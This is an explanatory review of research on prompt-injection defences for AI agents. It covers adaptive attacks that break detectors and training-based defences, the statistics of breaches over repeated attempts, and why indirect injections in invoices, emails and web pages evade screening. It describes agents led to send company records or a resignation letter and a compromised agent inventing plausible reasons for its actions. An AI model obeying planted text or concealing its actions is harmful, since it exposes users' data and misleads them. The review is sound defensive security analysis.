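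The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that trained on its own successes. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per test item. After each try, it received the defended system's output and a numerical score. The score depended partly on the probability that the attacked model assigned to the target text, which ordinary users of a chat service usually cannot see.

In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It received the attacked agent's output and a rating from another model. When the defence was a detector, it also received the detector's confidence score and verdict.

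The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the website reported whether each attack had succeeded. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

### Results by type of defence

The table gives results for the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the office, Slack and travel settings. Attack success rates are per scenario. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's 97 jobs that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

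| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Jobs completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
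| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two prompt-based defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's task after the untrusted text). Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent figure is for spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 already trained to resist injection. On Gemini, spotlighting hardly reduced the success of even static attacks. RPO, a system prompt tuned to prevent jailbreaks, failed 98 per cent of the time against the reinforcement-learning attack and 96 per cent against the gradient attack.

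Training-based defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks was 2 per cent, but the adaptive search succeeded in 96 per cent of scenarios. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues had reported a 58 per cent success rate against StruQ under an optimised attack. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect models against other attacks. Models became meaningfully more resistant only when developers generated new attacks throughout training.

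Two of the twelve defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The attacker got past it every time and made the protected model do a different task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as without the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they probably come from the planted text. On Llama 3.3, the attacker's search beat MELON in 76 per cent of scenarios without knowledge of its design and in 95 per cent with it.

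All eight static attack success rates for GPT-5 Mini were zero, with or without a defence, yet adaptive success rates ranged from 47 to 81 per cent. Static results were somewhat more informative on Gemini, where the two defences against which the static attack never succeeded also had the lowest adaptive success rates, though these were still 71 and 89 per cent.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The people had an advantage, since many of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. The competition's tables also show that 0.0 per cent of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 on one travel scenario, so the claim that people broke everything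 is true only if that figure was rounded down from a very small number above zero.

### Why the detectors failed

Many of the injections that got past the detectors read like ordinary business text, with no obviously harmful content and no open attempt to override the user. Office workers constantly ask each other to file, forward or confirm something, and such a request may be hostile only because of who wrote it and what the user wanted. A detector that receives only the text therefore has little evidence that the request is hostile.

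He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an attacker can reword the injection but not the user's request, yet most detectors do not check whether the agent's next action follows from that request.

An operator could lower the threshold to catch more of these messages, but the detectors were already blocking a lot of harmless text. With either the Protect AI detector or PIGuard, Gemini completed 38 of the 97 jobs instead of 72. PIGuard did stop some attacks, but the Protect AI detector stopped very few. With PromptGuard, Gemini completed only two fewer jobs, but the adaptive search still succeeded in 94 per cent of scenarios.

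### Was the test too hard on the defences?

The search attacker received each detector's confidence score, so it could tell which failed attempts came close. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works. This is realistic for Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, because anyone can download them and read the scores. It is less realistic for Model Armor, which is proprietary. Human participants produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors without seeing any scores, but they could watch the agent work, which someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger usually cannot do.

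Another complaint is that the study did not limit computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware does not offer the kind of security that encryption does. The search was fairly modest anyway, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The computing power an attack needs still matters to an operator whose attackers are mostly casual, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks.

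Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one defence at a time, although real products often combine several. They state that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails, but their tables give few figures for this. They did pair MetaSecAlign with each external defence. The search succeeded in 64 per cent of scenarios when PIGuard protected MetaSecAlign and in 61 per cent when PIGuard protected the ordinary Llama model, so the extra training gave no visible benefit in that pairing.

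According to the study, its results cannot rank all twelve defences. StruQ's 100 per cent refers to attacks that force a particular phrase into an answer, while MetaSecAlign's 96 per cent refers to attacks that cause unauthorised tool calls. The eight defences tested on AgentDojo are easier to compare, but each search ran only once per scenario, and results vary considerably between runs.

The main finding still holds despite these objections. The static scores were meant as evidence that the defences work, and one successful adaptive attack is enough to show that they were misleading, however much help the attacker had. However, the objections do mean that the attack success rates should not be read as estimates of how often a deployed product would fail, because few real attackers get this much feedback. The rates also do not show that the defences have no effect. Spotlighting reduced the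 success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent, a difference of about 22 scenarios out of 80, although Nasr and colleagues, who report these figures, conclude that prompt-based defences add no resistance. The gap is large, though some of it may be luck. PIGuard reduced the rate on all four models in the study.

Nasr and colleagues also did not test agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text, because the researchers' attacks would automatically fail in most of the scenarios. They noted that such designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. As of June 2026, it described these defences' resistance to a strong adaptive attacker as unknown.

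### Zhan and colleagues' earlier test

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result seven months before Nasr and colleagues. It covered eight defences for agents, including detectors, delimiters, warnings, paraphrasing and extra training. The test used 100 cases from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

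Every defence failed in more than half of the cases once attackers adapted their attack to it. Results from the original attacks were misleading. With no defence, the Llama agent carried out the planted instruction in only 9 per cent of cases, so a test that used only those attacks would have rated it fairly safe.

A trained detector from Protect AI initially caught 61 per cent of the attacks. After Zhan and colleagues optimised the attacks against both the agent and the detector, it caught 1 per cent of those aimed at Vicuna and 10 per cent of those aimed at Llama. Another filter looked for improbable strings of words, which automated attacks often produce. It caught 65 per cent of optimised attacks before the attacker adapted to it and 1 per cent afterwards.

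Zhan and colleagues had full access to the weights of the agents and detectors, and they did not test combined defences. They also optimised their attacks only for the agent's first action. When stealing data required a second step, the adaptive attacks made that step only slightly more likely to succeed.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives reason to doubt that attacks of this sort would work on a leading commercial model. On the small model Qwen3-4B, a gradient attack succeeded in 24.1 per cent of attempts, and a search that needed no access to the model's weights succeeded in 45.2 per cent. Attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. When the search could query GPT-5 directly, it succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts. An attacker who cannot practise on the target is therefore at a disadvantage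 that static and adaptive success rates alone do not show.

### Defences tested against adaptive attackers in 2026

He and colleagues tested seven defences on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B and took the most successful attack on each. The average success rate was 21.7 per cent for static attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, to save money, they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 chosen because they were vulnerable, so some of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

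Adding adaptive attacks to a model's training does not necessarily help. A study by He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate such attacks, but the attacker kept returning to two formats that worked. Training a model on these attacks made it slightly more vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Their defence, RETA, rewards the attacker for variety and trains the model to check whether each tool call follows from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded against RETA less than 10 per cent of the time. This is a much better result than any in Nasr and colleagues' table, but He and colleagues chose the attacks used to test their own defence.

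The same caution applies to *MINE* (2026), a defence that removes suspicious passages from a document. Its developers designed one attack using full knowledge of the defence, and it succeeded in 4.76 per cent of cases on one set of questions and 23.2 per cent on another. This is a tougher test than replaying known attacks, but a weaker one than facing an attacker who keeps revising after each failure.

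*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested defences against an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Across nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and only the exact-match output filter held. In separate tests with default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets in their prompts within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all.

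Leading models have since become much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) notes that fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks carried over from a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. People wrote those attacks creatively, but reusing them on a new model is again a static test. Kurakin and colleagues therefore built a stronger automated attacker, in which several agents search together and share what they learn.

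They tested it on 100 synthetic scenarios. In each, the attacker had to make the model call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of these calls were harmless, so a model could not pass just by detecting danger. The table shows attack success rates per scenario, with the Gemini models' external defences switched off.

| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
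|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by Gemini 3.6 Flash and two other Flash models. A developer with only those three attackers could have reported a perfect score on an adaptive test. The score fell when Argon itself was the attacker, so even a good adaptive result may not hold once a stronger model is released.

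Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with its deployed defences on, using the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios as Nasr and colleagues. With GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, as the attacker and at most 25 queries, they succeeded in 6 of the 80. A publicly available attack tool succeeded in 2. Both rates are far lower than those Nasr and colleagues found for older models, but the attacker was weaker and had far fewer queries, and the goals were openly malicious. The result therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the external defences.

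## How does the chance of a breach grow with repeated attempts?

If a filter stops 99 attacks in 100, an attacker who can send a hundred has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Any attack success rate therefore depends on how many tries the attacker had, and the rate for one try isn't enough to work out the rate for a hundred.

### The formula for independent attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If no attempt affects any other, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

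*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

When *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of a breach is 9.6 per cent after ten attempts, 63 per cent after a hundred and 99.3 per cent after five hundred. While *k* times *p* is small, the chance is close to *kp*, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. An attacker needs roughly 0.69/*p* attempts for an even chance of a breach, which is 69 when *p* is 1 per cent and 693 when it is 0.1 per cent. A filter that lets through a tenth as many attacks therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

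*LaCache* (2026), a paper on systems that reuse stored answers to similar questions, checks the formula against a simulation. Each attack text had about a 0.42 per cent chance of passing the system's two checks. The formula gives a 19.0 per cent chance that at least one of fifty texts will pass, and the simulation produced the same figure. But the simulation drew each text at random from the same pool and put it back, so the draws were independent by design.

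Real attempts may not be independent. An attacker who sends the same text a hundred times to a model and a filter that always respond identically has effectively made one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts differ only if the attacker varies the text or if the model or defence behaves randomly. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the attempts did differ.

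In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the most effective type of attack on a very small open model succeeded about half the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is more than 99 per cent. The estimate fell to 93.6 per cent (confidence interval 82.2 to 98.9) if the attacker sent the same prompt ten times, because some prompts work more reliably than others.

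### Why uneven difficulty flattens the curve

A published *p* is usually an average over many test scenarios, some of which are much easier to breach than others. The table shows three invented sets of scenarios, each with an average success rate of 5 per cent per attempt.

| How the 5% is spread | Breached after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario at 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
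| A tenth of scenarios at 50%, the rest at zero | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A smooth spread, with most scenarios very hard | 5% | 26% | 55% | 74% |

In the middle row, ten attempts are enough to breach nearly all the weak scenarios, and later successes only breach the same ones again. In general, the function (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is convex, meaning it curves upwards, so its average over unequal scenarios is higher than its value at the average *p*. All *k* attempts are therefore more likely to fail than the simple formula predicts, and the true breach curve lies below the predicted one.

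The last row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same family to describe how success rates vary between requests. With parameters α and β, the average rate is α/(α + β), and the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts on the same request is

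*P*(*k*) = 1 − ∏<sub>*j*=0…*k*−1</sub> (β + *j*)/(α + β + *j*)

For large *k*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrinks in proportion to *k*<sup>−α</sup>, a power law. The table uses α = 0.25 and β = 4.75, so once *k* is large, about 56 per cent of the scenarios unbreached after *k* attempts are still unbreached after 10*k*.

Researchers disagree about how closely real attacks follow this pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resending randomly altered versions of a prompt until one works. It argues that the success rate grows slowly but not as a clean power law, and uses a different distribution to describe the variation between prompts. The choice of distribution matters when predicting the result of a thousand attempts from a hundred, because the prediction depends on the hardest scenarios and a short test reveals very little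 about them. A scenario in which 200 independent attempts all fail could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5 per cent per attempt.

The flattening applies to an attacker who keeps trying the same target. If the attacker picks a new target at random each time, every attempt has the average chance of success, so the simple formula is correct. In the middle row of the table, a hundred attempts on one scenario breach it 10 per cent of the time, but one attempt on each of a hundred scenarios breaches at least one of them 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who will accept any victim therefore gains much more from repeated attempts than one who wants a particular company's data.

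### Published results for 1, 10, 15 and 100 attempts

Two benchmarks from Gray Swan, a security company, measure attack success by number of attempts. For the older one, thousands of expert red-teamers attacked leading models in an online arena, and Gray Swan selected attacks that also worked on other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on this benchmark from November 2025. Gray Swan built the newer benchmark with government institutes and AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 indirect injection attacks from a public competition. Anthropic published results for it in July 2026.

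The last column below applies the simple formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | More attempts | Published rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
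| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Every published rate is below the prediction. The gap for Opus 5 is uncertain because 0.2 per cent is rounded, and the unrounded value could give a prediction from 2.2 to 3.7 per cent. Rounding cannot explain the gaps for Sol or for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts.

A simple model reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose 63 per cent of the scenarios are vulnerable, each with a 7.5 per cent chance of a breach per attempt, and the rest are immune. The expected breach rates are then 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. Other mixtures would fit these three figures equally well, and the "immune" scenarios may just be very hard to breach. But the fit shows that differences in difficulty between scenarios alone could account for the whole shortfall.

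Anthropic's results for a newer model are similarly uneven. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 is less resistant than larger Claude models on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that most of its remaining weakness is in tasks where it operates a graphical interface. An average over all tasks would understate the risk to people who use the model that way.

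The attacks come from a fixed pool that people wrote before the test, so none of these figures measures how much an attacker learns from earlier attempts. The number of attempts is how many known attacks an attacker would have to try before finding one that works.

For a stored pool, *Depth, Not Breadth* uses an exact formula. If *s* of the *M* stored attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one success is

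*P*(*k*) = 1 − C(*M* − *s*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *M*. The 2026 benchmark has about 40 attacks per scenario on average. If one of the 40 works, 15 draws without repetition find it 37.5 per cent of the time, and 40 draws always find it. If none works, the scenario looks perfectly safe however many draws the tester makes, although a new attack might breach it at once.

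Comparisons between companies also need care because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but reached other developers' models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards should favour the competitors, yet a single attempt still breached Sol more often than fifteen attempts breached Opus 5. Anthropic also stopped reporting the older benchmark because it had become so easy for new Claude models that it no longer distinguished between them. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on the evaluations it does report.

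### Two hundred attempts by an automated attacker

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks. For Opus 5, the company published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table gives results with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards. Professional red-teamers, not Shade, wrote the attacks for the browser test.

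| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios breached | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

Attacks on coding and computer use succeed at almost the same rate per attempt, but the attacker breached a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. That scenario accounted for all of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts, so an operator whose product resembles it has a serious problem.

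Successes can cluster because some scenarios are easier to breach, or because an attacker who has found a text that works may keep using it. This clustering makes the rate per attempt a poor guide to the number of scenarios at risk, and the two measures can rank systems differently. In the browser test, Claude Sonnet 5 had a slightly lower rate per attempt with extended reasoning than without it (0.93 against 1.01 per cent), but attackers breached nine scenarios with it and seven without it. These are differences of one or two events, so neither setting is clearly safer.

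Anthropic reported Shade results for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In coding, a single attempt succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 10 per cent of cases. If the attempts were independent, that second figure would be 45 per cent. The 33 per cent for Opus 5 is not good evidence that it is weaker than Opus 4.5, because Gray Swan keeps improving Shade and the two models probably faced different attackers. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same attacker, which breached 23 coding scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 13 on Opus 5.

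The coding test also shows less about learning than the word "adaptive" implies, because Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before running it on the new ones. Much of the attacker's learning therefore happened before its first attempt on Opus 5.

### When the attacker learns

An attacker who learns from each failure has a chance of success that rises during the attack. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that attempt *i* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, then

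*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 43 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent. Learning can therefore raise the overall chance above what a constant rate predicts. Uneven difficulty lowers it, and a real test measures only the combined effect.

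In Kurakin and colleagues' tests of Gemini 4 Argon, with Argon as its own attacker, 150 queries breached 13 of 100 scenarios and 320 queries breached 34. At a constant success rate per query, about 26 would have been breached by 320 queries. The excess is consistent with an attacker that improves with practice, but with only 100 scenarios it could also be chance.

Data on human attackers come from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in which teams sent hostile emails to a simulated assistant. For each team that eventually beat a defence, the organisers counted its submissions before the first success.

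| Defence | Average submissions before first success | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | ±426 |
| TaskTracker, which reads the model's activations | 159 | ±519 |
| Language model as judge | 506 | ±948 |

On average, teams needed almost six times as many attempts to get past the judge as to get past the classifier. Measuring only whether a team ever succeeded would miss this difference, which matters to an operator who can detect and block a sender after fifty tries. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort a typical team would need.

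If every submission had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of tries needed for a breach would be about equal to the average. If the spread in the table is a standard deviation, the classifier's is almost five times its average, so some teams or tasks had much better odds than others. The average of 89 tries is then a poor guide to how long the filter will last, because a skilled team may need only a few.

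Teams in the contest may also have learned from earlier levels. They needed an average of 157 submissions to beat the classifier on the first level but only about 50 on each later one. They could have reused what had already worked, though other differences between the levels could also explain the drop.

### Five hundred rounds against nine defences

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) follows a learning attacker for much longer. Deep, Emmons and colleagues, from the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and tested nine configurations, one of which had no defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, acted as both chatbot and attacker.

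The attacker sent ten messages per round. Code scored each reply, and the attacker used the five best messages as the starting point for new ones. It also tried others from a library of more than 40 strategies. Each leaked secret added 0.3 to a reply's score, the chatbot's assigned name added 0.1, and each copied run of at least seven words from the system prompt added 0.05. Deep and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 or more as a critical leak.

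After 25 rounds, or 250 messages, only the undefended chatbot had reached that level. Every configuration except the two with an output filter had leaked something, though in some cases only a fragment scored at 0.05. The researchers then kept attacking each defence until it suffered a critical leak or reached 500 rounds.

| Single defence | Round of first critical leak | Messages sent, at most |
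|---|---|---|
| Input screening by phrase rules and a language model | 39 | 390 |
| Written orders not to reveal secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 | 840 |
| A ranking of instructions, described in the prompt | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

A test that stopped after 25 rounds would have missed all five failures. Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overstate a defence's strength, but by their figures even 100 rounds would have missed two of the five. A sixth configuration, which combined all the defences except the output filter, leaked fragments but had no critical leak in 500 rounds.

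In every campaign that ended in failure, the score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. Deep and colleagues read this as a probing phase followed by a breakthrough. However, an attacker who learned nothing and had the same tiny chance of success in every round would produce the same pattern, because a rare event also arrives suddenly after a long wait.

The small leaks are better evidence that the attacker learned. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the leak rate was 0.4 per cent over 25 rounds and 3.8 per cent over 277. The paper defines this rate as a share of rounds, but one leaky round in 25 would be 4 per cent, so the figures must be shares of messages, or one leak in 250 messages and about 105 in 2,770. A constant rate of 3.8 per cent would almost never produce so few leaks at the start, so the attacker probably improved.

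The order of the defences in the table is much less certain, because Deep and colleagues report only one extended campaign for each. The fastest campaign leaked at round 39 and the slowest at round 277, about seven times as long. If all five defences were equally strong and every round had the same chance of a critical leak, a gap at least that large would still appear about three times in four. The study therefore supports the claim that each of these defences can fail under persistent attack, but not that a ranking of instructions lasts longer than delimiters.

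An undefended Claude Sonnet 4.6 held out longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but this comparison has a similar limitation. Each model attacked itself, so Sonnet may have been harder to breach, worse at attacking, or both.

### Did the output filter really never leak?

The study's main claim is that output filtering had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Deep and colleagues tested the filter alone and with every other defence. They ran each configuration three times, with 500 rounds per run and ten messages per round. That makes 30,000 attacks in total, so 15,000 is probably the number for each configuration.

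The filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the system prompt. The scoring code checked for the same thing, an exact copy of a secret or of a run of words. The filter would therefore already have stopped any leak the scorer could count, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. The results of the 15,000 attacks mainly confirm that the filter's code worked.

Deep and colleagues concede that both the filter and the scorer miss paraphrases, indirect disclosure and secrets that the model encodes. They also describe attackers inferring information from changes in the chatbot's refusals. The scorer could not have counted these attacks because the secret never appeared in a reply. In one passage, they contradict the zero-leak result by writing that the attacker achieved complete disclosure "across all nine configurations tested".

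The scoring also did not steer the attacker toward this gap. The attacker built new messages from the highest-scoring ones, and a message that drew out an encoded secret would have scored zero. A fairer test would use a separate method to check for disguised leaks and reward the attacker for finding them.

The argument for exact matching is still sound, but it depends on how the comparison works, not on the number of attacks. Swept AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends before companies open such systems to the public.

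### What a tester should report

A tester should state how many attempts the attacker had in each scenario. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how easily unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison. In its original set-up, one jailbreak method got a single answer per request, while another could run five searches of up to five rounds each, for a total of up to 25 answers. A later comparison allowed both methods at most five answers.

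Feedback to the attacker matters as much as the number of attempts, so the tester should state what it could see after each failure. Readers also need to know whether the attacker practised on the same scenarios beforehand and whether it chose attacks from a fixed list or wrote new ones.

Results should include the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success, preferably at several attempt counts to show whether that share is still rising. For an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, the tester should repeat the whole campaign several times, because one campaign, even with thousands of messages, gives only one measurement of how long the first success takes.

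Few developers have published this much. VentureBeat compared the documents for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It found that OpenAI gave benchmark scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts, and that Google described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates by number of attempts. An adequate statement can be short, as Anthropic's computer-use result for Opus 5 shows. An attacker optimised on 14 scenarios made 200 attempts in each, succeeded in 0.54 per cent of attempts and breached one scenario.

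## Why is indirect prompt injection hard to screen out?

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never contact the application, because a user's own assistant fetches the planted text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and compared reading fetched text to running a program written by a stranger.

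They built mock assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for web search, email, an address book and memory. In one test, a hostile email made the assistant forward the planted text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. It ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but followed similar text when it read it on a web page. The demonstrations did not include success rates, and some of the attacks were fragile. For example, text planted in a software package could influence a code-completion tool, but had much less effect inside a large program.

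### One invoice at each control

Suppose a company's assistant can read and send email. A user asks it to record the amount and due date of a new invoice. Besides the usual details, the invoice contains a request to email copies of the company's recent invoices to an accounts address, which belongs to the attacker.

| Control | What it receives | Why the planted text may get through |
|---|---|---|
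| Screening of the user's message | A routine request about an invoice | The assistant has not fetched the invoice yet |
| Access filter | The user's identity and the invoice's permissions | The user is allowed to open the invoice |
| Screening of the fetched document | The invoice, usually without the user's request | Accountants and auditors often ask for copies |
| Marks around untrusted text | The invoice | The model needs some of the invoice for its task and may still act on the rest |
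| Safety classifier | The whole exchange | Its categories, such as weapons or violence, do not cover sending invoices |
| Output filter on the tool call | An email with attachments | The email contains no listed password or forbidden link |
| Output filter on the reply | The amount and due date | The reply is correct |

The company can lose its records even when every control in the table works as designed. The best clue is that the tool call does not match the request, since recording an amount and a date does not require sending anything. RETA, by He and colleagues, trains a model to look for such mismatches. But if the user had told the assistant to deal with the invoice, sending documents might be part of the job. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, OpenAI advises users to give specific tasks because broad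 ones make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

### Harmless words, harmful context

Suppose 1,000 invoices contain the same request for copies, and ten of them come from attackers. A detector that reads only the invoice text must give all 1,000 the same score, so it either raises 990 false alarms or misses all ten attacks. Better training cannot help because the difference is not in the text. The application needs other information to tell the invoices apart, such as whether the address matches the supplier's records.

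The resulting action can look just as ordinary. OpenAI describes a test in which its automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox that contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the resignation letter instead. A classifier for harmful content would not block that action, because a resignation letter is not harmful content.

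Planted text can also be vague. In their demonstrations, Greshake and colleagues often had to state only a goal, and the model supplied the method. When they told Bing Chat to persuade the user of something, it used familiar sales and scam techniques that the planted text had not mentioned, so a filter searching the document for those techniques would not find them.

### What the user does not see

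A user who noticed the extra request on the invoice might stop the assistant, but the text may be invisible. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat's browser sidebar followed instructions that a person viewing the page could not see. Code can strip out some invisible text, but an attacker can also put instructions in an image, or in plain view on page 40 of a contract that the user is relying on the assistant to read.

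The action may be hidden too, because users tend to look only at an agent's final reply. Most products for running agents also record tool calls, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that these records are too long and complex for people to check effectively. A compromised agent may also invent a plausible reason for what it did. In the invoice example it would not need one, because the user asked for an amount and a date and received both.

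### One page, many agents

Anthropic warns in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that a single piece of text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker does not have to choose a victim. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler has already found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

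If 20,000 agents read a page containing an injected instruction and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of obeying it, an average of 100 will do so. The agents' chances are linked, because many of them run the same model behind the same filter. A text that gets past one copy will probably get past most of the others. The attacker may also be able to subscribe to the same product, test the text, and publish only a version that has worked. The filter's average catch rate is then a poor guide to whether it will stop that text.

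### Entry points without a screen

Bing Chat's different treatment of typed and fetched text shows that a control can work on one source of input while another stays open. The number of sources has since grown. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page as places where its browser agent may encounter hostile instructions, and calls the total "effectively unbounded".

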